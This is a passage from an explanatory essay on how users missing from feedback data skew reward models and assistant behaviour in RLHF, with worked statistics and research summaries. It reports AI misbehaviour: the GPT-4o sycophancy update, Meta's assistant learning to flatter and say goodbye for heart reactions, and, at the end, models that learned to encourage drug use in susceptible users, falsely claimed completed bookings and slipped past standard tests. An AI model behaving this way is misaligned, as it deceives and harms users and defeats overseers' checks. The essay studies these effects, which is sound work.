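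Personal plans also have heavy users, and people's use grows with time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) followed a sample of accounts created between October 2025 and May 2026, and found that after six months people were sending 50% more messages a day than when they signed up and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI doesn't say how it treated people who had stopped using ChatGPT by then. If it left them out, the increase partly reflects who stayed. Either way, someone who gives up on ChatGPT after a fortnight leaves a few dozen messages at most, while an enthusiast adds thousands. Counted by message, the pool may therefore underrepresent the people who found ChatGPT least useful, who are among the lightest users.

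Published statistics use different units, and their headlines don't always make this clear. *The state of enterprise AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that enterprise customers' ChatGPT messages grew eightfold in a year, while each organisation's API use of reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers, grew 320-fold. The figures cover different products, so their ratio isn't meaningful, but anyone counting only messages would have missed most of the growth. TechInformed, summarising OpenAI's paper on organisations, counts people instead and reports that more than half of active users did documentation or technical writing at least once in a week. That count treats an employee who asked for one paragraph the same as a technical writer who produced a whole manual.

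The measured share of non-work use can also depend on whether messages or conversations are sampled. *How People Use ChatGPT* sampled conversations and then took one message from each, so a conversation of 50 messages counted as much as a conversation of two. Signals sampled messages directly, which gives the longer conversation 25 times as much weight. The paper put non-work use at 53% in June 2024, and version 3 of Signals puts it at 48.4% a month later. Work conversations may run longer, but OpenAI also changed other things between the two datasets, so the difference can't show whether they do.

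### Which unit matters for training?

The right unit of measurement depends on how the developer uses a conversation. If the developer keeps only the user's request as a prompt for the model to practise on, each request counts once, however long the original reply was. Message count is then the best guide. In the example, light users supply a third of the prompts before the exclusion and over half after it.

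In imitation training, the model learns to predict the reply token by token, so a long reply usually carries more weight than a short one unless the developer corrects for length. This gives heavy users more influence than their share of messages. A 1,500-token design document written for an engineer contains more tokens to learn from than five short answers about houseplants. Light users could therefore make most of the requests in the pool while most of the training is on replies to heavy users.

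When a reward model is trained on users' judgements, each data point is a rating or comparison. A satisfied subscriber who sends 400 messages a week but never rates a response contributes nothing to it directly, while someone who visits once, gets a bad answer and presses thumbs-down contributes one judgement. In the last two rows of the table, the people and messages are the same, but light users supply either a third or five sixths of the ratings, depending only on who chooses to rate responses.

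Signals doesn't help with this question because it counts messages, and its first version had no column for feedback. The people who rate also may not resemble the people who write. The two groups come from different sets of accounts, because rated conversations can include those from people who have opted out and from business customers.

Agents widen the gap between how much people use a model and how often they rate it. A programmer might spend an hour with a coding agent and get back 100,000 tokens of code, test results and explanation, then press thumbs-up once or not at all. In the same hour, someone asking quick questions could rate a dozen answers, producing far more explicit feedback per token. A developer can infer some of the programmer's opinion from implicit feedback, such as which changes the programmer kept, but only if the developer can see what happened to the code afterwards.

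Developers also partly decide who gives ratings. Anyone can press a thumbs button, so those ratings come from volunteers, but developers choose who is asked to compare two chatbot answers, and when. If a comparison appears after one message in every thousand, a heavy user in the example sees one about every two and a half weeks and a light user about once every two years, so heavy users give most of the judgements. If every account gets one comparison a month, light users get 95% of them. The choice of schedule is unrelated to consent, but it could determine whether the reward model is trained mostly on the judgements of heavy users or light users.

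## How do missing users change what a reward model learns?

Missing users distort a reward model only if they would have judged answers differently from the users who remain. The reason ratings are missing therefore matters more than how many are left. A developer could lose half its ratings and still train nearly the same reward model, or lose a tenth and train a noticeably different one.

### When is missing data harmless?

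Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value goes missing. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) describes the three standard types.

Data is "missing completely at random" if the gaps have nothing to do with the values. If a fault deletes every tenth rating from a developer's servers, the lost ratings resemble the rest, so the average hardly changes.

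Data is confusingly called "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on things the developer can observe. Suppose a developer keeps a random half of its German ratings and all its other ratings. Germans are underrepresented, but the developer knows by how much and can count each remaining German rating twice to correct for this.

Data is "not missing at random" if whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. If people who dislike an answer tend to close the window without rating it, the remaining ratings are too favourable, and those ratings alone don't show by how much.

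Gaps left by business contracts can be hard to correct, even though the developer knows exactly why the conversations are missing. Counting some ratings twice to make up for missing ones works only if there are similar ratings to count. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, call this requirement overlap, meaning that any text that could turn up where the model is used must have some chance of turning up in the training data. If a contract removes every conversation from a hospital, the developer has to assume that other users' ratings can stand in for the hospital's.

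Whether a developer can correct for opt-outs depends on why users opt out. The developer may know the country and subscription plan of those who left, and if they have the same preferences as users similar in those respects who stayed, it can correct for their absence. But if distrustful people both opt out and dislike flattery, the developer can't correct for this in the same way, because account records don't show who is distrustful.

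Whether someone rates an item often depends on what they think of it. In 2006, Marlin and colleagues asked listeners to Yahoo's internet radio service to rate ten randomly chosen songs, then compared the results with ratings the same people had volunteered earlier. Among the 5,400 listeners in the main analysis, four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. This was partly because listeners could steer the station towards music they liked, but 64.85% also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about.

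Feedback from chatbot users may overrepresent dissatisfaction. *WildFeedback* (2024), which builds training data from real conversations, found that users were more likely to give feedback when they were dissatisfied. That makes some sense, because complaining about a draft gets the user a better one and praising it doesn't.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone pastes a budget with the wrong total into an assistant and asks for a covering note. The assistant could give an agreeable answer, with the note and a compliment on the budget, or a blunt correction that starts by pointing out the mistake.

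Personal users account for 60% of use and prefer the agreeable answer 65% of the time. Business users account for 40% and prefer it only 30% of the time, perhaps because they would be held responsible for a mistake. The true average across all users is therefore 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 30% = 51%, an almost even split.

If contracts remove the business users, the developer sees 65%. A simple identity gives the size of the error:

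error = share missing × (average among those present − average among those missing)

The true average is a weighted average of the two groups, so leaving out business users causes an error equal to their share of all users times the difference between the groups' averages. Here, the error is 0.4 × (65 − 30) = 14 percentage points. The error is large only if both the share and the difference are large. If business users had the same tastes as everyone else, removing them would cause no error.

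Suppose a fifth of personal users also opt out of training, and these people prefer the agreeable answer only 45% of the time. For the average across all personal users to be 65%, those who remain must prefer it 70% of the time (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 45% = 65%). The missing users now account for 52% of use and prefer the agreeable answer about 33.5% of the time, so the error is 0.52 × (70 − 33.5), or about 19 points.

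An opt-out rate of one fifth is probably too high, since the British survey by Malki and colleagues implied that fewer than 8% of participants had opted out. If 8% of the personal users in the example opted out, with the same tastes, the developer would see 66.7% instead of 70%. Opt-outs would then add less than 2 points to the 14 from business contracts.

The example uses all current use as the standard, but a developer could choose a different one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's early work on this kind of training, acknowledges that the company's customers didn't represent all current or potential users of language models, let alone everyone the models affect. A developer might reasonably regard 65% as the right answer if it sells the model only to individuals, but that figure becomes a problem if it also sells the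 model to businesses.

### From preferences to rewards

Developers usually connect a reward model's scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that someone prefers A is:

P(A over B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If it is zero, people choose A half the time. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%. Running the formula backwards turns a percentage *p* into a gap:

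*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Training adjusts the scores to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. With enough comparisons between the agreeable answer and the blunt one, the gap between their scores settles at the value this formula gives. The gap is about 0.04 if everyone is in the data (51% choose the agreeable answer), 0.62 without business users (65%), and 0.85 without business users or people who opted out (70%). The reward model gives the two answers nearly equal scores when everyone is included, but removing business users makes the gap in favour of the agreeable answer about fifteen times as large.

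Missing users can skew a reward model even when it is trained well. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, a reward model fitted perfectly to the true distribution of comparisons recovers the true rewards. By the same reasoning, one fitted perfectly to a skewed distribution recovers skewed rewards.

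Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem either. Developers usually set aside some comparisons and check whether the reward model predicts them. If those comparisons come from the same pool as the training data, the model's prediction of 65% matches the 65% in the test data, and the model appears accurate. Marlin and colleagues warned that in recommendation systems, the error measured on such a test can be an arbitrarily poor estimate of the true error.

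### Why doesn't more data help?

Collecting ten times as many comparisons from personal users would make the developer's 65% estimate more precise, but it would still be 14 points too high. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) explains that more votes help if annotators are a random sample of the population, because the average of their votes is then unbiased and its variance shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of votes. Without random sampling, more votes still reduce the variance but don't remove the bias.

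Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expresses the error as a product of three terms:

error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the data, *σ* is the standard deviation of the thing being measured (how much it varies between people), and *ρ* is the correlation between a person's value and whether that person is in the data. The identity is exact and needs no assumptions about how people came to be included. The number of people in the data appears only through *f*.

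In the worked example without business users, *f* is 0.6, *σ* is about 0.5 and *ρ* is about 0.34, which gives the same 14-point error. Meng also converts such errors into an effective sample size, which is the size of a random sample that would typically be just as far off. Here it is about 13, so asking 13 randomly chosen users would be roughly as accurate as recording the judgement of every personal user, however many there are. With the opt-outs, the effective sample size drops to 7.

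*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined a pandemic survey run through Facebook that collected about 250,000 responses a week. Harvard (2021) reports that the survey's effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10. A poll of 1,000 people, whose organisers gave tablets to participants without internet access, came close to the official figures. Meng calls this the big data paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong answer.

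As in the Facebook experiment, the problem shrinks when the data covers nearly everyone. But *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) notes that even a small bias is very hard to overcome with data from less than about 99% of the population, and business contracts keep AI developers' coverage well below that.

Much smaller correlations can be harmless, though. Suppose the two answers differ only in whether the covering note uses bullet points, which personal users prefer 65% of the time and business users 63%. Contracts still remove 40% of use, but the error is only 0.8 points because the correlation between preference and inclusion is about 0.02. The reward gap is 0.62 instead of 0.58, a difference few people would notice.

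One dataset can therefore be good for one question and bad for another. Meng analyzed a large survey from before the 2016 American presidential election, measuring the correlation between intending to vote for a candidate and being included in the survey. It was close to zero for Clinton in most states, but about −0.005 for Trump, because his supporters were less likely to respond. Meng calculates that even with a correlation this small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, would give an estimate only about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

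Few people rate chatbot answers, so even a weak correlation between what users prefer and whether they give ratings can skew the data a lot. Suppose users are evenly split between preferring agreeable and blunt answers, and those who prefer agreeable ones give ratings on 1.05% of occasions, while the others do so on 0.95%. The correlation is only about 0.005, and no one looking at the product would notice the difference in behaviour. But the developer would see a 52.5% preference for agreeable answers instead of 50%, an error of 2.5 percentage points. If the developer had data on 60% of occasions, the same correlation would cause an error of only 0.2 points.

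### Too few examples, or the wrong average?

A reward model can make errors because its training data contains too few examples of a task, or because the data contains plenty of examples but from the wrong mix of people. Developers need to tell these problems apart because they call for different remedies.

Tender documents are probably a case of too few examples. If the pool contains 40 comparisons of tender documents instead of 40,000, the reward model has to extrapolate from what people liked in cover letters and reports, and its scores could be wrong in any direction. A developer can find the shortage by counting the comparisons, and more comparisons from almost anyone who understands tenders would make the scores more accurate.

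In the budget example, the reward model learns the wrong average. Even with a million comparisons of agreeable and blunt answers, its scores would be precise, but the preference they imply would still be off by 14 points. The developer couldn't detect this error by counting examples or fix it by collecting more comparisons from the same people.

A reward model can avoid some of this error if its input shows what the disagreement depends on. It scores each answer together with the user's request, so it can learn different standards for different requests. Suppose preferences depend on the task rather than the person, so that anyone checking a company's accounts tends to want blunt corrections and anyone planning a household budget tends to want encouragement. Some freelancers check company accounts on personal plans. The reward model can learn from their data that blunt answers suit company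 accounts, and apply this to an accountant at a large firm whose conversations were not in its training data. The contracts then reduce the number of examples the developer has but don't shift the model's standard for accounts.

This depends on freelancers and employees having similar tastes, and on the request revealing the task. A bookkeeper at an insurer and the volunteer treasurer of a tennis club might paste in similar spreadsheets and type the same sentence. The bookkeeper wants to hear about any error immediately, while the treasurer would like some thanks first. The reward model receives the same request from both, so it has to give each answer the same score for both users.

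Lin and colleagues distinguish observable from unobservable shifts between the training data and the real world. Unobservable shifts include differences in who wrote or labelled the text, and in information that a human reader would notice but that is lost when the model converts the text into numbers. Standard adjustments, such as reweighting, address only observable shifts.

Developers can give a reward model information about the rater. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) compares chatbots using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that includes the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. If one of these is unknown, its adjustment is zero, so the prediction falls back on what people in general prefer. The model would presumably make much the same prediction for a group that never rated anything.

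A reward model may be able to learn a group's preferences even from a small share of the data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tests a way of training reward models for several groups at once, including a minority that supplied only 1% of the data. The minority's average score was 0.017 with this method, compared with −0.038 under an earlier approach and a target of 0.032. So if a few business customers agree to share their data, a developer might learn a good deal about what such customers want, provided that it knows which comparisons came from them and that these customers resemble the ones who refused.

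### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's feedback but isn't given to the reward model. Their main example is an imaginary chatbot that helps American teenagers apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a government grant for students from low-income families. Most of its customers are well off and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but very harmful to poorer students, who may not find out how they could afford college.

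If the reward model were given each student's family income, it could learn to recommend the grant to those who need it, even if they were a small minority of customers. Without that information, it has to combine everyone's preferences into one score.

Getting the business users back would correct the count of preferences, but the data still wouldn't include how much each answer matters to people, because a comparison records only which one they prefer. In the budget example, suppose the 51% who prefer the agreeable answer would each pay £1 for it, while the other 49% would each lose £1,000 if the mistake went unnoticed. A reward model trained on everyone would still score the agreeable answer slightly higher.

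Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is, in effect, the share of people who prefer it to each alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The result assumes every pair of answers is compared equally often.

Missing users can change which answer wins under this rule. The budget example can show this if we add a tactful correction, which thanks the user and then points out the mistake, and replace the earlier percentages with fixed rankings. One group of personal users accounts for 40% of use and ranks the answers, from best to worst, as agreeable, tactful, blunt. A second group of personal users accounts for 20% and ranks them tactful, agreeable, blunt. Business users account for the remaining 40% and rank them blunt, tactful, agreeable.

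| Answer | Average share preferring it, everyone | Average share preferring it, without business users |
|---|---|---|
| Tactful correction | 60% | 67% |
| Agreeable answer | 50% | 83% |
| Blunt correction | 40% | 0% |

When the data includes everyone, the tactful correction scores highest because it is the first choice for a fifth of use and an acceptable compromise for the rest. When the business users are missing from the data, there is less need for a compromise, and the agreeable answer scores highest. The assistant then stops mentioning the mistake, even though many of the remaining users would have been happy with a tactful correction.

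Developers can't simply work out the hidden groups from the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover how much people value each answer on average, even from unlimited comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that choices between two answers can't identify the types of annotator behind them, so people would have to rank at least three.

Several comparisons from the same person would help. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that the average value can't be recovered if each user supplies only one comparison. Separating chats from user IDs, as Anthropic does, could make it harder to link comparisons from the same person.

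How quickly people choose may also indicate how strong their preferences are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average strength of preference among anonymous annotators who disagree. This method could help with the £1 and £1,000 problem, but only for people who are in the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested what happens to a reward model when one kind of judgement is missing. They trained reward models on a public dataset of comparisons in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They then gave the models pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into producing harmful content.

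| Comparisons used in training | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Leaving out the harmlessness comparisons doubled the rate at which the reward model preferred harmful answers, and leaving out the helpfulness comparisons made it no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Real groups of users probably differ less from each other than raters given different instructions do, so the effect of losing business users should be smaller. But the experiment used real human judgements, and it confirms that a reward model's scores depend heavily on whose judgements it is trained on.

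A method called distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range is a sign that people disagree for reasons missing from the model's input. In one version, the information available to the model explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. However, the method can't detect disagreement with people missing from the data. If the data included only personal users, and they all liked an answer that every business user would have hated, the range could still be narrow.

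### What does training do to minority preferences?

Training can exaggerate the split in preferences that the reward model learned. Xiao and colleagues describe a case in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, so the reward model scores the first answer slightly higher. If training only maximises the score, the assistant learns to give the first answer every time.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is the assistant as it was before this stage of training. A number called *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If training runs to its ideal end point, the result for two answers is:

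odds of A after training = odds of A in the reference model × e^(reward gap / *β*)

Dividing by a small *β* magnifies the reward gap. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that researchers typically set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1. When *β* is 0.1, an answer that 80% of people prefer appears 99.9999% of the time.

The table applies the formula to the budget example, assuming that the reference model gives the agreeable answer half the time.

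| Whose judgements are in the data | Prefer the agreeable answer | Reward gap | Assistant gives it, *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| Personal users only | 65% | 0.62 | 65% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| Personal users who haven't opted out | 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% |

At *β* = 0.1, an assistant trained on everyone's judgements points out the mistake in about 40% of conversations, while one trained without business users does so in about 0.2%. A 14-point error in the data therefore changes the assistant's behaviour by about 40 points. The opt-outs make almost no further difference, because blunt corrections are already so rare.

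At *β* = 0.01, the assistant is almost always agreeable even with everyone in the data, so missing users matter little in this example. They would matter much more if leaving them out changed which answer had the majority. If business users preferred the agreeable answer 25% of the time instead of 30%, the true average would be 49%. The assistant would then give the agreeable answer about 2% of the time with business users in the data and nearly always without them.

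Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this "preference collapse", where training virtually disregards the minority's preferences. They attribute it largely to the reference model. If that model almost never gives blunt corrections, the trained model may not give them either, even if users strongly prefer them. In tests on two small language models, the reference model often gave one answer in a generated pair a much higher probability than the other, possibly because the answers differed in length. The reference model could therefore hide or worsen the effect of missing users.

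Researchers disagree about the cause of collapse. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the form of the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the reward causes it, and that the penalty only counteracts it. Both accounts predict the same result in the budget example, because a small *β* makes the penalty weak and lets the reward dominate. They differ mainly over which part of the training method to change.

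The percentages in the table aren't forecasts for any real assistant. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cautions that whether training makes a model's answers more uniform than people's depends on the reward, the reference model and the human answers used for comparison. Developers can also stop training early, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the bias without removing it. The usual values of *β* come from published research, so commercial developers may use others.

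Favouring the majority can be right when raters disagree by mistake. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one widely used dataset, and that much of this was probably random error. If 65% of raters pick the correct sum and 35% misread it, an assistant should give the correct sum every time, not 65% of the time. Amplifying the majority's preference does harm when the minority has a good reason to want something else, as the business users do.

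Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, called preference matching, which aims to make the assistant's answers match the reward model's percentages. In their tests, it reduced the mismatch between the two by 29% in one model and 41% in the other. In the budget example, a perfect version would reduce agreeable answers from 99.8% to 65% for the assistant trained without business users. That would still be 14 points above what all users want, because the reward model's training data lacked the business users' preferences.

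## What is known about the effect on model behaviour?

No published experiment appears to compare two versions of the same assistant, one trained with data from the users whom contracts and opt-outs exclude and one trained without it. Developers can't easily run this experiment because they have promised not to train on those users' conversations. They could instead remove another group from the data they do have, such as API customers who share their traffic in exchange for free tokens, and see how the assistant changes, but nobody seems to have published that either.

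The most relevant evidence comes from experiments that change who rates a model's answers. Studies of live products show how real users' feedback affects a model, but they don't compare it with feedback from people whose data is missing.

### Changing the raters

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. They trained separate copies of the same models on ratings from women or men, liberals or conservatives, and White or Black participants. The groups in each pair supplied equal numbers of ratings on answers drawn from the same set, so the copies differed mainly in whose ratings they were trained on.

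Across seven models, the copies trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than those trained on men's, by 0.035 on the researchers' scale. That difference is about a seventh of the 0.242 reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings, compared with no training. Answers showed slightly more emotional awareness after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives' (a difference of 0.049), and on White participants' ratings than on Black participants' (0.046). Training on ratings of one quality didn't carry over to the other. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

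Losing business users could have a smaller or larger effect than this. The experiment replaced one group entirely with another, whereas a business contract removes one group from a mixture, which should change the model less. But business users and other users may disagree more about what makes a good answer than men and women disagree about toxicity. The participants also knew that their ratings would train future models, and the ultimatum-game experiments found that such knowledge can change people's decisions.

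The method of combining ratings affected toxicity more than the choice of raters. When the researchers kept only the majority's view of each answer, toxicity fell by 0.158 instead of 0.242. When they kept only answers on which all raters agreed, it fell by 0.039. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so the last rule must have discarded most of the data, which may be part of why toxicity fell less.

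The number of users also seems to matter. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on users' reactions in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. It compared datasets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the one with more users consistently produced the better reward model. Losing users can therefore make a reward model worse, even if the remaining users write enough to replace the missing conversations. But if millions of users remain, the benefit of having more may already have levelled off.

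Peng and colleagues also found that a small share of judgements can have a large effect. People often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so the researchers used another model to find and correct 572 such complaints in a dataset of about 186,000 examples (0.3%). With the correction, the reward model scored a proper refusal higher than the alternative in 90.4% of tests, compared with only 28.5% without it. The uncorrected model was much better at favouring helpful answers when the request was harmless (97% instead of 72%), presumably because it gave low scores to nearly all refusals. A small group of missing users might matter as much if hardly anyone else gave feedback on some question, but this is an analogy, since the researchers corrected misleading labels and didn't remove any people.

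### Do different raters want different amounts of flattery?

The budget example assumed that business users want blunt corrections more than personal users do. Nobody has measured this directly, but *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares three sets of human preferences collected in different ways. Volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a public website, voted for the better of two chatbot answers. Paid crowdworkers made similar choices for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and annotators recruited in five countries did so for the Community Alignment dataset.

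The researchers used a language model to grade how much each answer validated the user's claim. They then took how often people preferred the more validating answer and subtracted how often they preferred the less validating one. A positive number means people leaned towards validation.

| Conversations | Arena volunteers | HH-RLHF crowdworkers | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
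| All | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

All the figures are percentage points. The overall preference for validation is weak, and much of it comes from conversations where the user was right. But when the user made an invalid moral claim, the volunteers strongly preferred answers that supported it, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred answers that did not.

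This could be a problem for a developer that relies on volunteers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of who gave the ratings, because the three groups judged different conversations under different instructions. A volunteer choosing a favourite chatbot may apply different standards from an annotator in a study of values, even if the two are otherwise alike.

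The figures on stakes don't consistently support the budget example. If people want more honesty when a mistake would harm them more, their preference for validation should shrink as the stakes rise. It shrank among the crowdworkers but doubled among the volunteers. Business conversations may well have higher stakes on average, but this evidence doesn't establish whether losing them would make a reward model favour validation more or less.

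### Training without some of the data

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, compared models trained with and without data covered by opt-outs, but the opt-outs came from websites rather than users. They pre-trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of web text, either including or excluding sites whose robots.txt files refused AI crawlers. The exclusions removed 8% of the full collection.

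On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without those sites averaged 42.8%, compared with 42.5% for the model trained with them. Removing a further 1,158 news publishers made almost no difference. But models trained without the excluded sites did worse in narrower areas, on facts from tables and lists and on claims designed to mislead them, and leaving out major medical publishers reduced their medical knowledge.

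Losing professionals' conversations from the training data might affect an assistant similarly, with little change in most conversations and a real loss in a few fields. But Fan and colleagues think other sites made up for much of the missing news by republishing it or reporting the same facts, whereas nobody republishes a hospital's private conversations with an assistant. The experiment also tested models' factual accuracy, and a model can answer medical questions accurately while still addressing doctors as if they were patients.

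Research on deletion applies less directly to chatbots. Dam (2023), in *Delete My Account*, simulated people deleting their data from the training sets of classifiers, models that sort things into categories. The harm to the classifiers depended strongly on how much data was deleted, which dataset it came from and how biased the deletions were. Dam had to assume what people would delete because there was no credible data on it.

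Cianfarani and Cohen (*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, 2026) found in computer vision experiments that carefully chosen deletion requests can significantly alter a model. They studied people who coordinate their requests or adapt them as they go. Most chatbot users do neither when they delete a chat, though people in an organised campaign might.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of user ratings contributing to bad behaviour in a released assistant is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

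OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI didn't report how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

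The tests before launch mostly looked good. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the product, so a model trained to win approval was likely to do well. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's launch checks tested for sycophancy, and the company released the model because users had responded well.

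By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that GPT‑4o was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The episode shows that rewarding a model for users' approval can do harm, but not that excluding users did any. OpenAI hasn't said whether the people missing from its ratings would have judged the answers differently, and the same thing might have happened with ratings from every user. If business customers dislike flattery, their ratings would have discouraged it, but the primary reward signal already did so and wasn't strong enough to prevent it.

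Ratings may not fully explain sycophancy either. OpenAI noticed that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This effect arises during use, so better ratings data wouldn't necessarily remove it.

### A live test with heart reactions

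Meta ran a more controlled test of training on user approval, using the "Love" reactions that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's answers (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about 0.1% of messages get one. These reactions are concentrated in conversations where people bond with the AI, ask for recommendations or work on personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

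The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight the hearts received, and randomly assigned each user to one of them.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
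| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking. The reward model for hearts also tended to penalise proper refusals, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract this.

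This experiment is probably the best evidence from a live product that unrepresentative feedback can change an assistant's manner. A small share of messages, mostly of a few kinds, received hearts, and training on those hearts made the assistant more likely to say things that suit those conversations. But the skew came from when people choose to send a heart. The experiment did not examine the effect of consent rules, or test whether hearts from a more typical group of users would have led the assistant to behave differently.

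Work on a related problem suggests that this kind of skew makes models worse. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, trained reward models on signals such as whether users copied or skipped an answer, and corrected for some answers being more likely than others to draw any reaction. The resulting reward models were accurate and improved the assistants trained with them. The method deals with answers that draw no reaction, but it has no information about users who are missing from the data altogether.

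Developers can also give user signals less influence. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied the main reward, because user signals remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta kept only two predictions of user behaviour, whether people would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used them to select training examples. The absence of some users affects such a model less than one trained directly on heart reactions, but it still has some effect because the annotators judged conversations taken partly from real traffic.

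### Learning to target a few users

Training on user feedback can also harm a minority whose feedback is in the data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs. In another, they asked an assistant to book a flight, but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed.

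The models mostly behaved well at first but became harmful within a few rounds of training. The therapy assistant encouraged drug use when the user would reward it for doing so, and the booking assistant falsely claimed to have booked flights.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapist's users susceptible, meaning they would give a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement. The other 98% rewarded sensible advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from background details about them and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

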